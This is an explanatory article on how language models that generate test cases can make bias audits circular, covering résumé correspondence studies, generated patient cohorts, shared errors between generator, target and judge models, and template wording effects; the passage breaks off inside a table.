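# Circularity when language models generate the test cases used to audit bias

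## Bias audits with generated test cases, and how they become circular

A bias audit of a language model tests whether the model treats people differently because of the group they belong to. An auditor gives the model cases that match except for a detail suggesting race, sex, age or another characteristic, and then compares the decisions. The cases may be job applications, patient histories, loan requests or ordinary chatbot questions. People used to write them by hand or adapt them from real documents. Since the early 2020s, auditors have increasingly used another language model to write them. This saves time and money, but it can make the audit's result depend on the same model, or the same learned associations, that the audit is meant to check. This dependence is called *circularity*.

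The *generator* is the language model that writes the test cases. The *target model* is the model being tested for bias, and a *judge* is a model that scores the target model's answers. A *synthetic suite* is a set of test cases written wholly or partly by a generator. *Real records* are cases that arose outside the test, such as actual applications or patient notes.

### The hiring experiment

The design is much older than language models. Economists who compared the employment of Black and white workers in survey data could never rule out that employers saw relevant differences the survey had missed. Some researchers instead trained pairs of actors, one from each group, and sent them to the same job interviews. But no two actors match in every respect, and the actors know what the study is about. In one American project, the first day of training included an introduction to employment discrimination,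 and someone who expects discrimination may behave in a way that provokes it. Researchers can avoid using actors by sending paper applications instead.

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave half the résumés distinctively white names and half distinctively Black ones. Résumés with white names got about one interview callback for every 10 sent, and those with Black names about one for every 15. Because the names were assigned at random, only the name could explain the gap. In later audits, the name is called a *marker*, the detail that shows which group a person belongs to. Two versions of a case that are meant to differ only in the person's group form a *counterfactual pair*, and the difference in outcomes between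 groups is the *disparity*, here roughly three percentage points. The design also works well at a larger scale. *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* reports on more than 83,000 applications to 108 companies, where Black names lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points.

Bertrand and Mullainathan started with résumés that real job seekers had posted online, and altered them enough to protect the owners. They sorted the résumés into stronger and weaker ones before assigning names. They took the names from Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979, then asked people in public places in Chicago, 30 for each name, which race they would attribute to it. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which failed this check even though the birth records marked both as distinctively Black. Both the résumés and the names were therefore based on evidence from outside the research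 team. When a language model generates the test cases, its output replaces that evidence.

Even a careful experiment of this kind has a weakness, and it bears directly on generated cases. The size of the disparity depends on which applications the researcher sends. In Boston and Chicago a stronger résumé brought white applicants nearly 30% more callbacks and Black applicants a smaller gain, so the gap widened as quality rose. Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012), works through a more damaging version of the point, which the economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman had raised in 1993. Suppose an employer invites an applicant when the quality shown on paper plus the quality the paper does not show exceeds some threshold. Suppose also that the hidden part has the same average in both groups but varies more in one of them, with standard deviation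 σ. Then, with no penalty on either group,

chance of an invitation = Φ((quality shown − threshold) / σ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take résumés that fall one unit short of the threshold, and let σ be 1 for one group and 1.5 for the other. The chances are about 16% and 25%, a nine-point disparity in favour of the more variable group. With résumés one unit above the threshold they are about 84% and 75%, and the disparity has changed sign. Nothing about the employer differs between the two experiments.

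*Do Field Experiments on Labor and Housing Markets Overstate Discrimination?* re-examines ten studies that had enough information to correct for the problem. The housing results held after the correction, but just over half of the labour-market estimates fell to near zero, lost statistical significance or changed sign. Random assignment of names shows what caused the difference among the applications sent, but the difference may differ in size among the applications employers normally receive, depending on how closely the two sets resemble each other.

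### Why auditors turned to generators

The obvious reason to generate test cases with a language model is to save time. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, point out in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* that firms retrain and redeploy their matching software far faster than anybody can write dozens of matched résumés for each type of job. Existing fairness toolkits do not solve this problem, because they require a labelled task and a real population of users, and they produce no test data.

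Many collections of real applications also do not record race or disability, so the auditor cannot tell who belongs to which group. Generated cases avoid this problem because the auditor assigns each one a group from the start.

Auditors also generate test cases to protect privacy and to test a use before it exists. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic regard studying model decisions in specific real applications as the gold standard. But such studies need a partner organisation for each application, raise ethical problems about experimenting on real people, and cannot cover applications that nobody has built yet. The team wanted to cover decisions across society, from mortgages to parole. Their study became a common starting point for later work and shows the standard pipeline clearly,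 though the model they tested, Claude 2.0, is long out of date.

### The pipeline, step by step

To choose which decisions to test, Tamkin and colleagues gave a language model a few examples from finance, law, careers and education and asked for more kinds of decision about a single person. They then fed its answers back and asked for others until they had 96 topics. The model's output therefore determined which decisions the audit covered. The final list includes mortgages, organ transplants and security clearances, as well as minting an NFT and judging a figure skating competition. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model here may bias the range of applications they consider.

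The generator next writes *templates*, texts with blanks that the auditor can fill with different groups. It received one example, about a mechanic seeking bail on a drug charge, and a list of rules. Each template had to contain blanks for age, race and gender, end in a yes-or-no question for a third party, and make "yes" the good outcome for the person. It also had to lean towards "yes" while mentioning some factors against. That last rule roughly fixes how strong the applicants are across the whole suite, and applicant strength is what caused the trouble in the hiring experiments. Within that limit, the generator picks the facts, such as the job, the savings, the references and the one drawback. The researchers read all 96 templates and kept 70, discarding those that broke the rules, for example where "yes" was not clearly good for anybody.

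The third step fills 70 templates with every combination of nine ages, three genders and five racial or ethnic categories, which makes 9,450 questions. A language model filled in the blanks and was allowed to fix minor problems of grammar or flow, so two versions of a question may also differ outside the blanks. In a second set of questions, a name and pronouns replaced the stated race and gender. Surnames for most groups came from US census data. For first names, the team asked a language model for ten per combination of race and gender, whereas the hiring experiment had used birth records. When human raters guessed race from the finished names, they were right every time for the white and Asian names but only 58% of the time for the Black ones. They guessed the gender correctly for non-binary names in 39% of cases. A name that only weakly signals race or gender produces a weak effect however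 biased the target model is, and the authors suspect that this partly explains the smaller disparities they found with names.

The next step is to query the target model, which the generator affects only through the text it has already written. Tamkin and colleagues asked Claude 2.0 for a "yes" or "no" and recorded the probability it assigned to "yes", so they didn't need a judge. Audits with open-ended answers need a judge or some other scoring rule, which adds another set of assumptions.

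The team scored the answers by converting the probability p into log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), and measuring each group's difference from a white 60-year-old man. Log odds are useful here because differences in probability shrink near 0% and 100%, and most answers in the suite lean one way. However, a score of +1.0 can correspond to a rise from 50% to 73% or from 95% to only 98%. The same score can therefore represent a disparity in decisions of 23 percentage points or 3, depending on how borderline the cases are.

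The last step was to aggregate the results with a regression that separated the general effect of each characteristic from effects specific to each of the 70 questions. Plain averages over the templates gave nearly the same estimates. Claude 2.0 favoured women, non-binary people and non-white people, and disfavoured older people. When the team had a language model rewrite the questions in other styles, the effects kept their direction but sometimes changed in size, and an emotional style made them larger. This is decent evidence that the finding doesn't depend on one phrasing. However, the results are still averaged over the generator's list of topics, so approving a merchandise return counts about as much as approving a mortgage.

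Human raters gave 405 ratings to 135 of the filled questions, with an average of 4.76 out of 5 for whether a question was well written, sensible and free of formatting errors. The ratings did not cover whether the applicants in the questions resembled the people who really apply.

### Three routes to circularity

The most obvious way for an audit to become circular is for the generator and the target model to be the same model. A model asked to write a typical loan application from a 70-year-old draws on the same associations it will later use to assess that application. If those associations leave out a difficulty that older borrowers face, the test will leave it out too. Tamkin and colleagues describe their generator only as "a language model", so readers cannot tell how far this applies to their study.

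In *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Parziale, Catolino and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o mini both to generate bias tests and as one of the three models tested. It first turned 1,508 pairs of stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences into short entries, each with a topic, a disadvantaged group and an advantaged one. It then wrote pairs of questions from the entries, such as how emotional sensitivity affects the lives of gay men and how it affects the lives of straight men. The researchers reviewed the entries and some of the questions by hand, and they warn that the generator's errors or biases may carry over into the results. On their chosen measure, GPT-4o mini failed 75% of a sample of the tests, Mistral-7B 89% and Llama-2-7B 93%. The study's design cannot show whether GPT-4o mini did best because it is more even-handed than the other two,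 which are small models from 2023, or because of self-bias, the advantage a model gains on tests that it wrote or graded itself.

**Different models with the same associations.** Yashwant and colleagues recommend using one developer's model to write the résumés and another developer's model to score them. This deals with one model's stylistic quirks. How much else it removes depends on how different the models really are. The best evidence on that comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions they had both answered wrongly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the average was 60%, compared with a third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, it was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

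Their regression gives a rough estimate of how much a split between families reduces shared errors. On the larger leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies and with different architectures shared about 40% of their wrong answers. Being from the same company added about 7 percentage points, and having the same architecture added about 8, so most of the agreement remains after the split. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, so better models may not solve the problem.

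Rating job applicants is closer to a bias audit than answering exam questions is. Kim and colleagues had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of real résumés and job descriptions. On the pairings that people had also rated, the models' departures from the human ratings correlated at about 0.65, and whether two models came from the same company made no clear difference. Some of that correlation is an artefact, because all the models are compared with the same human rating and any error in it shows up as a shared departure. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. These call for even more caution, because an event that surprises everyone pushes every forecaster's error in the same direction. The paper's explanation, that the developers train on largely the same public internet, is still plausible.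 In a small exploratory result from *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), four models from two providers all got six of 46 hard questions wrong, and the wrong answers that models from the two providers shared tended to be confident ones. None of these results is a direct measure of shared stereotypes, but they make it unsafe to assume that a generator and a target model are independent because two companies built them.

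**The judge may share the generator's assumptions**, even when the target model is quite unlike both. Suppose a generator writes applications in which older candidates always "would need some training", and the target model rejects them for that reason. A judge that shares the assumption will rate the rejection as fair. Kim and colleagues show the same mechanism with factual questions. They used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, so the judge passed every wrong answer that matched its own. Judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, often by more when judge and model came from the same company, and underrated models that were more accurate.

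Circularity can hide a real bias or produce a false one, so auditors have the same reason to check the test whether they find no disparity or a large one. It hides a real bias when the generator never writes the cases in which the bias appears, when the target model does not recognise the marker of group membership, or when the judge shares the bias. It produces a false one when the generator writes slightly weaker qualifications for one group, so that a fair target model correctly prefers the other, or when the scoring rule counts harmless differences between answers as unfair.

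### How far the reported figure can be from the true one

Write t(x) for the disparity on case x: the difference in the target model's decisions when the person's group changes and nothing else does. The quantity wanted is the average of t(x) over real cases. A synthetic suite gives, at best, the average of t(x) over generated cases. In practice two further errors come in. Call m(x) the part of the measured difference that arises because the marker changed something besides the group, and s(x) the error in scoring. Then

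reported − true = (average t over generated cases − average t over real cases) + average m + average s,

with the last two averages taken over the generated cases.

A wrong mix of test cases can greatly distort a bias audit even when every case is flawless. Suppose the disparity between groups is 10 points on borderline cases and 0 on clear ones, because strong applicants are accepted and hopeless ones rejected regardless of group. Suppose also that 40% of real cases are borderline, but the generator tends to produce clear-cut cases and only 5% of its cases are borderline. The audit would then find an average disparity of 0.5 points, when the real one is 4.

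| | Share of borderline cases | Disparity on borderline cases | Disparity on clear cases | Average disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real cases | 40% | 10 points | 0 points | 4 points |
| Generated cases | 5% | 10 points | 0 points | 0.5 points |

The true disparity is 4 points, but the audit reports 0.5. Generating more cases would only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong number. If 80% of the generated cases were borderline, the audit would instead overstate the disparity, at 8 points. An auditor who knows the real shares can correct for this by reweighting, but finding those shares requires real records. The effect also appears in practice. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found gaps of up to 12% in interview rates when they added realistic context to simple tests on which the same models had looked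 fair.

Researchers have long worried that a marker of group membership may also convey other information. Bertrand and Mullainathan preferred names to markers such as membership of a minority organisation, because a membership tells the employer about more than race. They also used mothers' education, taken from birth certificates, to check whether their names were signalling social class, and found little sign of it. Generated variants can differ in many more unintended ways. Yashwant and colleagues write a neutral résumé first and then have the generator add the group details, with instructions to keep skills and experience fixed. They describe adding one characteristic at a time, but each variant in their worked example combines several. One variant differs from the reference applicant in having a disability and also in knowing English, which many employers have good reason to value.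 A reward for knowing English could cancel out a penalty for the disability, and the audit would detect neither.

The same authors propose a check on whether the generator has altered qualifications. They compute

drift = |s(variant, job) − s(base, job)|,

where s is the similarity between a résumé and the job description (a different s from the scoring error above), and treat a large systematic value as a warning. But s is also the score by which the ranking system under test orders the candidates. So the check measures the very difference that the audit is looking for, and a high value could come from a careless generator or from a biased ranking system. Their justification is that qualifications, and not group details, drive the score, which is what the audit was supposed to find out. Independent readers who compare the two résumés without seeing any score would do better. The authors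 did compare a sample with real résumés for the same role, but they call that comparison directional and leave a rigorous one for later.

Scoring error can outweigh everything else in a bias audit. Parziale and colleagues counted a test as failed when the answers to two versions of a question were less than 0.9 similar, and they scored the same answers with three similarity measures. For GPT-4o mini, a measure based on which words occur together failed 75% of the tests. Another, based on a neural network's representation of meaning, never failed more than about 6%. They chose the measure that flagged the most failures. Without an independent record of which answers were unfair, there is no way to know from a high count whether the measure is sensitive or indiscriminate. A good answer about the lives of gay men should also differ somewhat from one about straight men. Parziale and colleagues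 concede that varied answers may be appropriate, and they leave the final verdict to a human tester.

These errors can also offset each other. In the worked example, variants that made one group look slightly less qualified might add 3.5 points of false disparity, and the audit would then report exactly 4, the true figure. A single match like this is weak evidence that a suite is sound, because the next target model may respond differently to the missing borderline cases and the weakened résumés.

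### Construct validity

Psychologists faced the general form of this problem when they began testing for things nobody can observe directly, such as personality. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A synthetic test suite that returns 0.5 when the true value is 4 may give the same result every time and still lack construct validity.

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 expert reviewers examine 445 papers on language model benchmarks, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A language model produced at least some of the items in 31.2% of the benchmarks, and 17.1% used a language model as judge at least in part. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to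 compare results. The sample covers benchmarks of every kind and excludes those that companies release without peer review, so the figures describe the field in which bias audits developed but provide little information about the audits themselves. The coding also required a fair amount of judgement, and agreement was only moderate on the papers that two reviewers read.

The review separates several kinds of validity, which helps classify the checks that auditors perform. Face validity means that a test looks reasonable, and the ratings that Tamkin and colleagues collected are evidence of little more than this. Content validity means that the items cover everything important in the thing measured, which in a bias audit includes borderline cases. Ecological validity means that the test reflects real settings, and predictive validity means that its results predict what later happens there.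 These last two are the hardest to establish for a generated suite because auditors cannot do so by reading the cases.

Bean and colleagues advise developers to verify the quality and relevance of every item, especially in large or automatically generated sets, and to sample items so that they represent the whole range of the task. They also compared GPT-4o mini's choices with human labels on 50 papers before relying on it for the first screening of papers for their review. It scored 84% on F1, which combines the share of relevant papers it found with the share of its picks that were right.

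## Stereotypes in the people a language model invents

A bias audit can only show how the target model treats the people in its test cases, and the generator that writes those cases also invents the people. When a prompt doesn't specify a characteristic, the generator chooses it and may never include some kinds of people. When a prompt names a group, the generator may change other details about the person to match, so that a counterfactual pair differs in more ways than the auditor intended. The best counts of who gets left out come from medicine, while the best evidence that generators change other details comes from résumés and short stories.

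### Who appears in the cases

Medical schools that lack clinical placements have begun to use generated patients for teaching. In *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025) had two OpenAI models invent 250 UK patients each and compared the patients with the 2021 census of England and Wales. They did not steer the models towards any age, sex or ethnicity, because they wanted to see the models' defaults. Both models are now old. One was a January 2024 version of GPT-3.5, and the other was a July 2024 version of GPT-4o mini, which the paper calls GPT-4 mini.

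| | Census | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 49% | 64.7% | 92.8% |
| Youngest and oldest | all ages | none under 25 or over 47 | none under 25 or over 56 |
| Aged 35 to 39 | 6.7% | 59.2% | 2.4% |
| Aged 45 to 49 | 6.4% | 22.4% | 70.8% |
| Different full names | – | 104 | 9 |
| Patients called John | – | 113 of 250 | 186 of 250 |

Neither model invented anyone under 25 or aged 60 or over, although these age groups make up just over half of the census population. A tool that estimates ethnicity from names using census data classed 74.4% of the GPT-3.5 patients as White British, exactly the census share. It classed none as Black or Asian, although these groups make up 12.7% of the population. This set would therefore have passed a check on the largest group alone. The other set had only nine names, too few for the tool to process.

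A model sent the same prompt 250 times tends to repeat its most typical answer, and a competent auditor would reject a set of test cases with 186 people named John. Auditors usually specify the characteristics they want to test, but the model fills in the others with the same defaults. An audit of racial bias that specified race and sex but let one of these models choose age would compare Black and white patients only in early and middle adulthood, so it could not detect a bias that affects only older patients.

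When a prompt names a disease, the generated records can exaggerate the disease's real demographic pattern. For *Evaluation and Bias Analysis of Large Language Models*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had seven open models from the Llama 2, Qwen and Yi families, all released in 2023, each write 1,000 health records for each of 20 diseases. They then compared the shares of each sex and race with published US figures. About 76% of real American patients with multiple sclerosis are women, but one Qwen model made 97.3% of them women. Its 1,000 records included 27 men, while a representative sample would include about 242. High blood pressure is almost evenly split between the sexes, yet the larger Llama 2 model made 95.7% of those patients male. An auditor using that model's 1,000 records to test whether a target model overlooks high blood pressure in women would have only 43 cases.

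The errors in race followed no such consistent pattern. On average, the models under-represented Hispanic patients by 11.9 percentage points. Yi-6B generated too many white patients, and the larger Yi-34B generated too many Black patients. Huang and colleagues also describe Asian patients as systematically under-represented, but the average shortfall was only 0.8 points, with a standard deviation of 12, so the error varied widely from model to model.

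Larger models in the study had stronger skews and more often stated both the patient's sex and race, from 63% of records for the smallest model to 97% for the largest. Complete records therefore do not show that a set is representative. The study's seven models, all from 2023, are not enough to tell whether the trend with size has continued.

*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) provides data on whether a mixture of generators would help, though that was not the study's purpose. Three Chinese models from roughly 2023 and 2024, Qwen-turbo, Ernie-lite and Baichuan2-turbo, wrote cases of high blood pressure, diabetes and hepatitis B, and the study compared the 8,289 valid cases with national surveys. All three models made too many hepatitis B patients highly educated, but elsewhere they often erred in opposite directions. The diabetes figures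 show this most clearly. The last column is a simple average of the three models.

| Patients with diabetes | National survey | Qwen | Ernie | Baichuan | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnic minority | 7.5% | 20.2% | 2.1% | 0% | 7.4% |
| Low education | 45.5% | 14.9% | 84.1% | 27.0% | 42.0% |
| Low income | 43.2% | 13.2% | 61.1% | 23.1% | 32.5% |

Averaged across the three models, the ethnicity and education of the invented patients are close to the truth, although each model on its own is far off. The pooled test therefore found no significant bias in either for diabetes. But if each model writes the same number of cases, Qwen supplies about nine in ten of the minority patients, which the pooled totals don't show. A comparison of minority and Han patients would then largely compare Qwen's writing with that of the other two models, and any difference in style or detail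 could look like ethnic bias in the target model.

For their own test of diagnosis and treatment, Liu and colleagues took 19 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and changed only the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. This is more cautious than generating cases, because the medical facts come from outside the models.

### What else changes with the group

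An auditor can correct each group's share of the cases by requesting a set number for each group. The generator then has the group as part of its input while it writes, which can make the two halves of a pair match less closely.

In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025) measured the effect in résumés. In mid-2024 they had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés, 20 for each combination of 54 occupations and 32 names. They matched the 16 women's names and 16 men's names for popularity, familiarity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. The women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men, had graduated 1.3 years more recently and had 0.92 years less relevant experience. The pattern also held when the model chose the applicant's name and gender itself.

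According to US census data, working women and men do not differ systematically in age, so the age gap is a distortion. The census comparison does not cover years of experience, and some of that gap may be real. Whether it is real would matter a great deal if the cases were meant to resemble the population. But a counterfactual pair is supposed to hold experience equal, so a real difference undermines the pair as much as an invented one.

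Suppose a generator gives every man ten years of experience and the matching woman nine. The target model awards 2 points for each year and then adds d points if the applicant is a woman, where d is zero for a fair model and negative for one that penalises women. The man scores 20 and the woman 18 + d, so the audit reports a gap of

(18 + d) − 20 = d − 2.

| How the target model treats equal candidates | What the audit reports |
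|---|---|
| No difference (d = 0) | Women score 2 points lower |
| 2 points in favour of women (d = 2) | No difference |
| 2 points against women (d = −2) | Women score 4 points lower |

This audit fails a fair model and passes a biased one. The missing 2 points are the error m(x) in the formula for the reported disparity. The error can be much larger when the target model has a cut-off. If the model rejects everyone with less than ten years of experience, the one-year difference becomes a 100-point disparity in acceptances.

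The auditor can record each applicant's experience and adjust for it with a regression, but this works only if experience varies within each sex. If every man has ten years and every woman nine, the regression cannot separate the effect of sex from the effect of the extra year. The adjustment also covers only what the auditor recorded, and a generator can give men and women different job titles, team sizes or wording for their achievements.

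How much such an error matters also depends on the target model. Guilbeault and colleagues had the same GPT-4o mini score its résumés from 1 to 100. With occupation and name held constant, the score rose by an average of 0.04 points for each year of the applicant's age. An age gap of 1.6 years would therefore produce a negligible false difference of about 0.06 points, even though the stereotype in the résumés was consistent.

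The study also reports that age raised men's scores more than women's, and concludes that the model favours older men. That conclusion has the same weakness as the invented audit above. The model wrote every résumé, and the regression held occupation and name constant but not the rest of the content. The model may have given the older men better careers, in which case their higher scores could be fair.

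### Associations in newer models

All the generators discussed so far date from 2023 or 2024, and developers have since put much work into fairness. *StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of newer models. Most of the researchers work for Giskard, a company that sells testing for AI systems. In it, 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote about 650,000 stories in ten languages. Each prompt specified one characteristic of the main character, such as a low income, and one of 36 situations, such as playing chess or going to hospital, and asked for about 200 words that revealed a lot about the character's background. The models chose everything else. Three models then read each story and recorded the character's age, job, religion and other characteristics.

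To find associations, the authors calculated how much more often a trait b appeared when the prompt had fixed the trait a:

lift(a, b) = P(b given a) / P(b).

They kept statistically significant pairs with a lift of at least 2. If 10% of characters overall work in the arts, for example, at least 20% of non-binary characters must do so for the pair to count. This left 1,580 associations. A panel of 247 people in the UK then rated them, and an association counted as harmful if its median rating was at least 4 out of 5.

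Each of the 23 models produced between 20 and 45 harmful associations. All of the models placed non-binary characters in the arts and creative industries, and 12 placed Jewish characters in finance. More capable models did not produce fewer harmful associations. A fifth or a quarter of the associations (the paper gives both figures) appeared in at least half of the models, so an auditor who switches to another company's generator will often get the same ones.

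Harmless associations also matter in an audit. Each model produced around 200 of them, such as the link between old age and retirement, which would be unobjectionable in a story. In a test of loan decisions, however, if the generator describes the older applicant as retired, that applicant also has no salary, which is a financial reason for the target model to treat the older and younger applicants differently.

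The same 23 models also rated the associations for harm. Le Jeune and Rivera Campos (2026), in *Every frontier LLM generates harmful stereotypes in open-ended generation*, a summary on the company's website, report that every model wrote associations that it also rated as harmful. The summary is less exact than the paper in places. For instance, it says that all 23 models linked high income with being Jewish, while the paper counts 10 models. But the claim about harm ratings is consistent with the paper's finding that the models' average ratings agreed moderately well with the human ones (rank correlation 0.62).

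This is less contradictory than it sounds, because a model writes one story at a time, and a single story about a non-binary painter stereotypes nobody. The association appears only across hundreds of stories. An auditor therefore needs to count traits by group across the whole suite, because asking the generator to check each case for stereotypes will miss it. The models also rated stereotypes about income, education and employment as slightly less harmful than people did, even though these were among the characteristics with the most harmful associations, which is another reason to keep the generator and the judge separate.

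Prompting a model for diverse and inclusive characters made little difference, but forbidding stereotypical depictions reduced the number of harmful associations. About half of the harmful associations a model produced appeared in only one or two of the ten languages, so a generator that produces none in English may still need a separate check before it writes test cases in Italian or Hindi.

The study itself is partly circular, because two of the three models that read the stories, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, were also among the 23 that wrote them. If a story does not mention a job, a reader with the same associations as the writer might supply the stereotypical one. The researchers told the readers to answer "unknown" in such cases, and checked 30 stories by hand in English and French. The readers contradicted the human answer 4.8% of the time overall, but 13.3% for the character's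 profession, which many of the harmful associations involve. Errors of that size probably don't explain a pattern that all 23 models share, but they make the exact counts uncertain.

### Writing a neutral résumé first

To keep the group from influencing the qualifications, Yashwant and colleagues have their generator write neutral résumés first and add the group details afterwards. The neutral résumés contain no name, age, photo, nationality, religion or disability. Some must suit the job and others must not, so that the audit can also catch a target model that promotes unqualified people from a favoured group.

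In the worked example, both applicants would now have ten years of experience and the false gap would disappear. This is a clear improvement on writing each person from scratch, as long as the generator does not change the qualifications when it adds the details. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the authors have not published the code, prompts or résumés, though they offer access on request. ManpowerGroup, which employs most of the authors, has an interest in showing that software of this kind is fair.

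The published results leave the question open. Across nine sets of group details, applicants moved an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places in a list of 100. Before ranking, the software had reduced every résumé to its role, skills, speciality, expertise, education and domain, which should have removed most personal details. The movement could come from details that remained, from small changes to the qualifications during rewriting, or from random variation in the software's summaries. A placebo would help to distinguish these causes. The generator would rewrite the résumé without adding any group, and the auditor would record how far the applicant moved. The paper has no such control, because it compares the neutral version only with itself, which gives no movement by definition.

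All nine sets of versions also scored slightly higher on average than the neutral one. The increases were at most 0.0074 on a scale that runs to 1, and only one was statistically significant. But if any added personal detail raises the score a little, comparing a marked résumé with a bare one measures the effect of adding detail as well as the effect of the group. Comparing a woman's name with a man's name is safer because both versions carry a marker.

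The neutral résumé may not be neutral either. Yashwant and colleagues code theirs as a young French man without a disability who lives near the job and speaks only French. The prompt forbids nearly all of this information, so the coding is an assumption about how the résumé will be read. Other evidence on whether an unmarked person is male by default is mixed. The patients that Veenhuizen and O'Malley collected were mostly men called John, but in the résumé experiment by Guilbeault and colleagues, the unnamed applicants were older and more experienced than the women and younger and less experienced than the men. Proxies can also remain after the name is removed, since graduation dates suggest an age and many French job titles have a masculine or feminine ending.

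A hint of this kind does less damage than it might, because it is the same in both versions of a pair. If the base résumé describes a typically male career, the target model receives that career under both names, and the comparison is fair for that career. But the test then leaves out people with other careers, including women whose working lives differ from men's, so the problem of who appears in the audit remains.

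To cover both kinds of career, an auditor can have the generator write some base résumés for men and some for women. A simple program, not the generator, then removes the original names and puts a man's name and a woman's name on every résumé. With the figures from the worked example and a fair target model, the scores are:

| | Man's name | Woman's name |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé written for a man (10 years) | 20 | 20 |
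| Résumé written for a woman (9 years) | 18 | 18 |

The original audit compared the top left cell with the bottom right one and found a gap of 2 points. In the full table, the scores within each row are the same, so the target model did not respond to the name. The generator's stereotype accounts for the 2-point difference down each column. If the target model deducted 2 points from every woman's score, the right-hand column would contain 18 and 16, and the scores within each row would differ by 2 points, the true size of the bias.

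This design suits markers that a program can swap without changing anything else, which is harder to do with age. If the program inserts an age of 58 into the résumé of someone who graduated six years ago, the target model may react to the odd combination. If the generator adjusts the dates, it has to add decades of work or leave those decades unexplained, and either choice changes the qualifications. The auditor must decide whether a long work history is part of being older or a separate qualification to hold equal, and that decision determines which disparity the audit measures.

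## Templates and repeated wording in generated tests

When a program swaps the names in a test case, the two versions are identical except for the name. But a small change to the surrounding text can change the measured disparity. Researchers learned this from hand-written templates, and generators were supposed to solve the problem by supplying more varied wording.

### What went wrong with hand-written tests

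Most early bias tests for language software used very few templates. The Equity Evaluation Corpus, published in 2018, contains 8,640 sentences built from 11 templates, such as "The situation makes [person] feel [emotion]". Other researchers paid crowd workers to write pairs of sentences, which gave more natural text but less control.

Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021), in *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, looked for threats to construct validity in two benchmarks written by crowd workers, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, and two built from templates, WinoBias and Winogender. They found that the benchmarks' makers had often not spelled out what they were measuring. Kardkovács, Djennane and colleagues (2025), in *BTC-SAM*, repeat an example from CrowS-Pairs. Its first sentence expresses the stereotype that Asian people cannot drive because of the shape of their eyes, and its second replaces "Asian"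 with "White". A language model may assign a lower probability to the second sentence simply because that sentence describes white people wrongly.

Even a sound pair may give a result that holds for only one wording. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded the templates of four existing tests by hand without changing their meaning, then ran both versions on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. One test checked whether the model rated sentences about men as more positive than the same sentences about women. In that test, rewording changed the verdict for 13 of 40 templates. Nine no longer showed a significant bias in favour of men, three began to show one, and one switched to favouring women.

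Another test measured what percentage of positive traits the model linked more strongly with men than with women. It was 22% with the template "X is Y", 67% with "X was Y" and 6% with "X can be described as Y". The difference between 6% and 67% would reverse a conclusion about which gender the model links with more positive traits. Some of the paper's headline percentages sound worse than they are, since an 81% fall in one measure was a fall from 3.7 points to 0.7.

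Winogender asks whom a pronoun refers to, and its score is the percentage of sentence pairs in which a model's answer changes when "he" becomes "she". In *The Tail Wagging the Dog*, Selvam, Dev and colleagues (2022) found that adding clauses such as "who just returned from the beach", or replacing words with synonyms, changed which model looked more biased.

| Version of Winogender | SpanBERT | UnifiedQA, small | UnifiedQA, large |
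|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 5.8% | 15.4% |
| Clause after the occupation | 4.5% | 5.5% | 23.5% |
| Clause after the other person | 10.3% | 8.0% | 15.8% |
| Synonyms | 7.9% | 7.5% | 15.8% |

SpanBERT and the small UnifiedQA model tie on the original test. SpanBERT looks better when the sentences say the engineer has been to the beach, and worse when they say the client has. This is possibly because models have tendencies unrelated to occupations, such as linking "she" to the nearest person, and the test counts them as stereotypes. The team also inserted adjectives, but those results are weaker evidence because the adjectives included "beautiful" and "strong", which may carry gender associations.

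All of these models are old and weak, and an extra clause should affect stronger ones less. But *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 93 studies, describes a test in which small edits still made GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash change their yes-or-no answers, in some settings more than 30% of the time.

A model's disparity varies across reasonable wordings of the same test. The auditor wants the average over the wordings the model will receive in use, and a handful of templates gives a poor estimate of that average. A generator can write thousands of wordings cheaply.

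### How the newer suites add variety

Kardkovács and colleagues built BTC-SAM to test sentiment software, which labels text as positive or negative. The user enters only a type of bias and the groups, for example "gender" and "he, she". The generator, either GPT-3.5 or Llama 3 8B, lists stereotypes about each group, such as "leader" for men and "nurturer" for women. It then writes test sentences in four stages.

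| Stage | What the generator writes | Cases |
|---|---|---|
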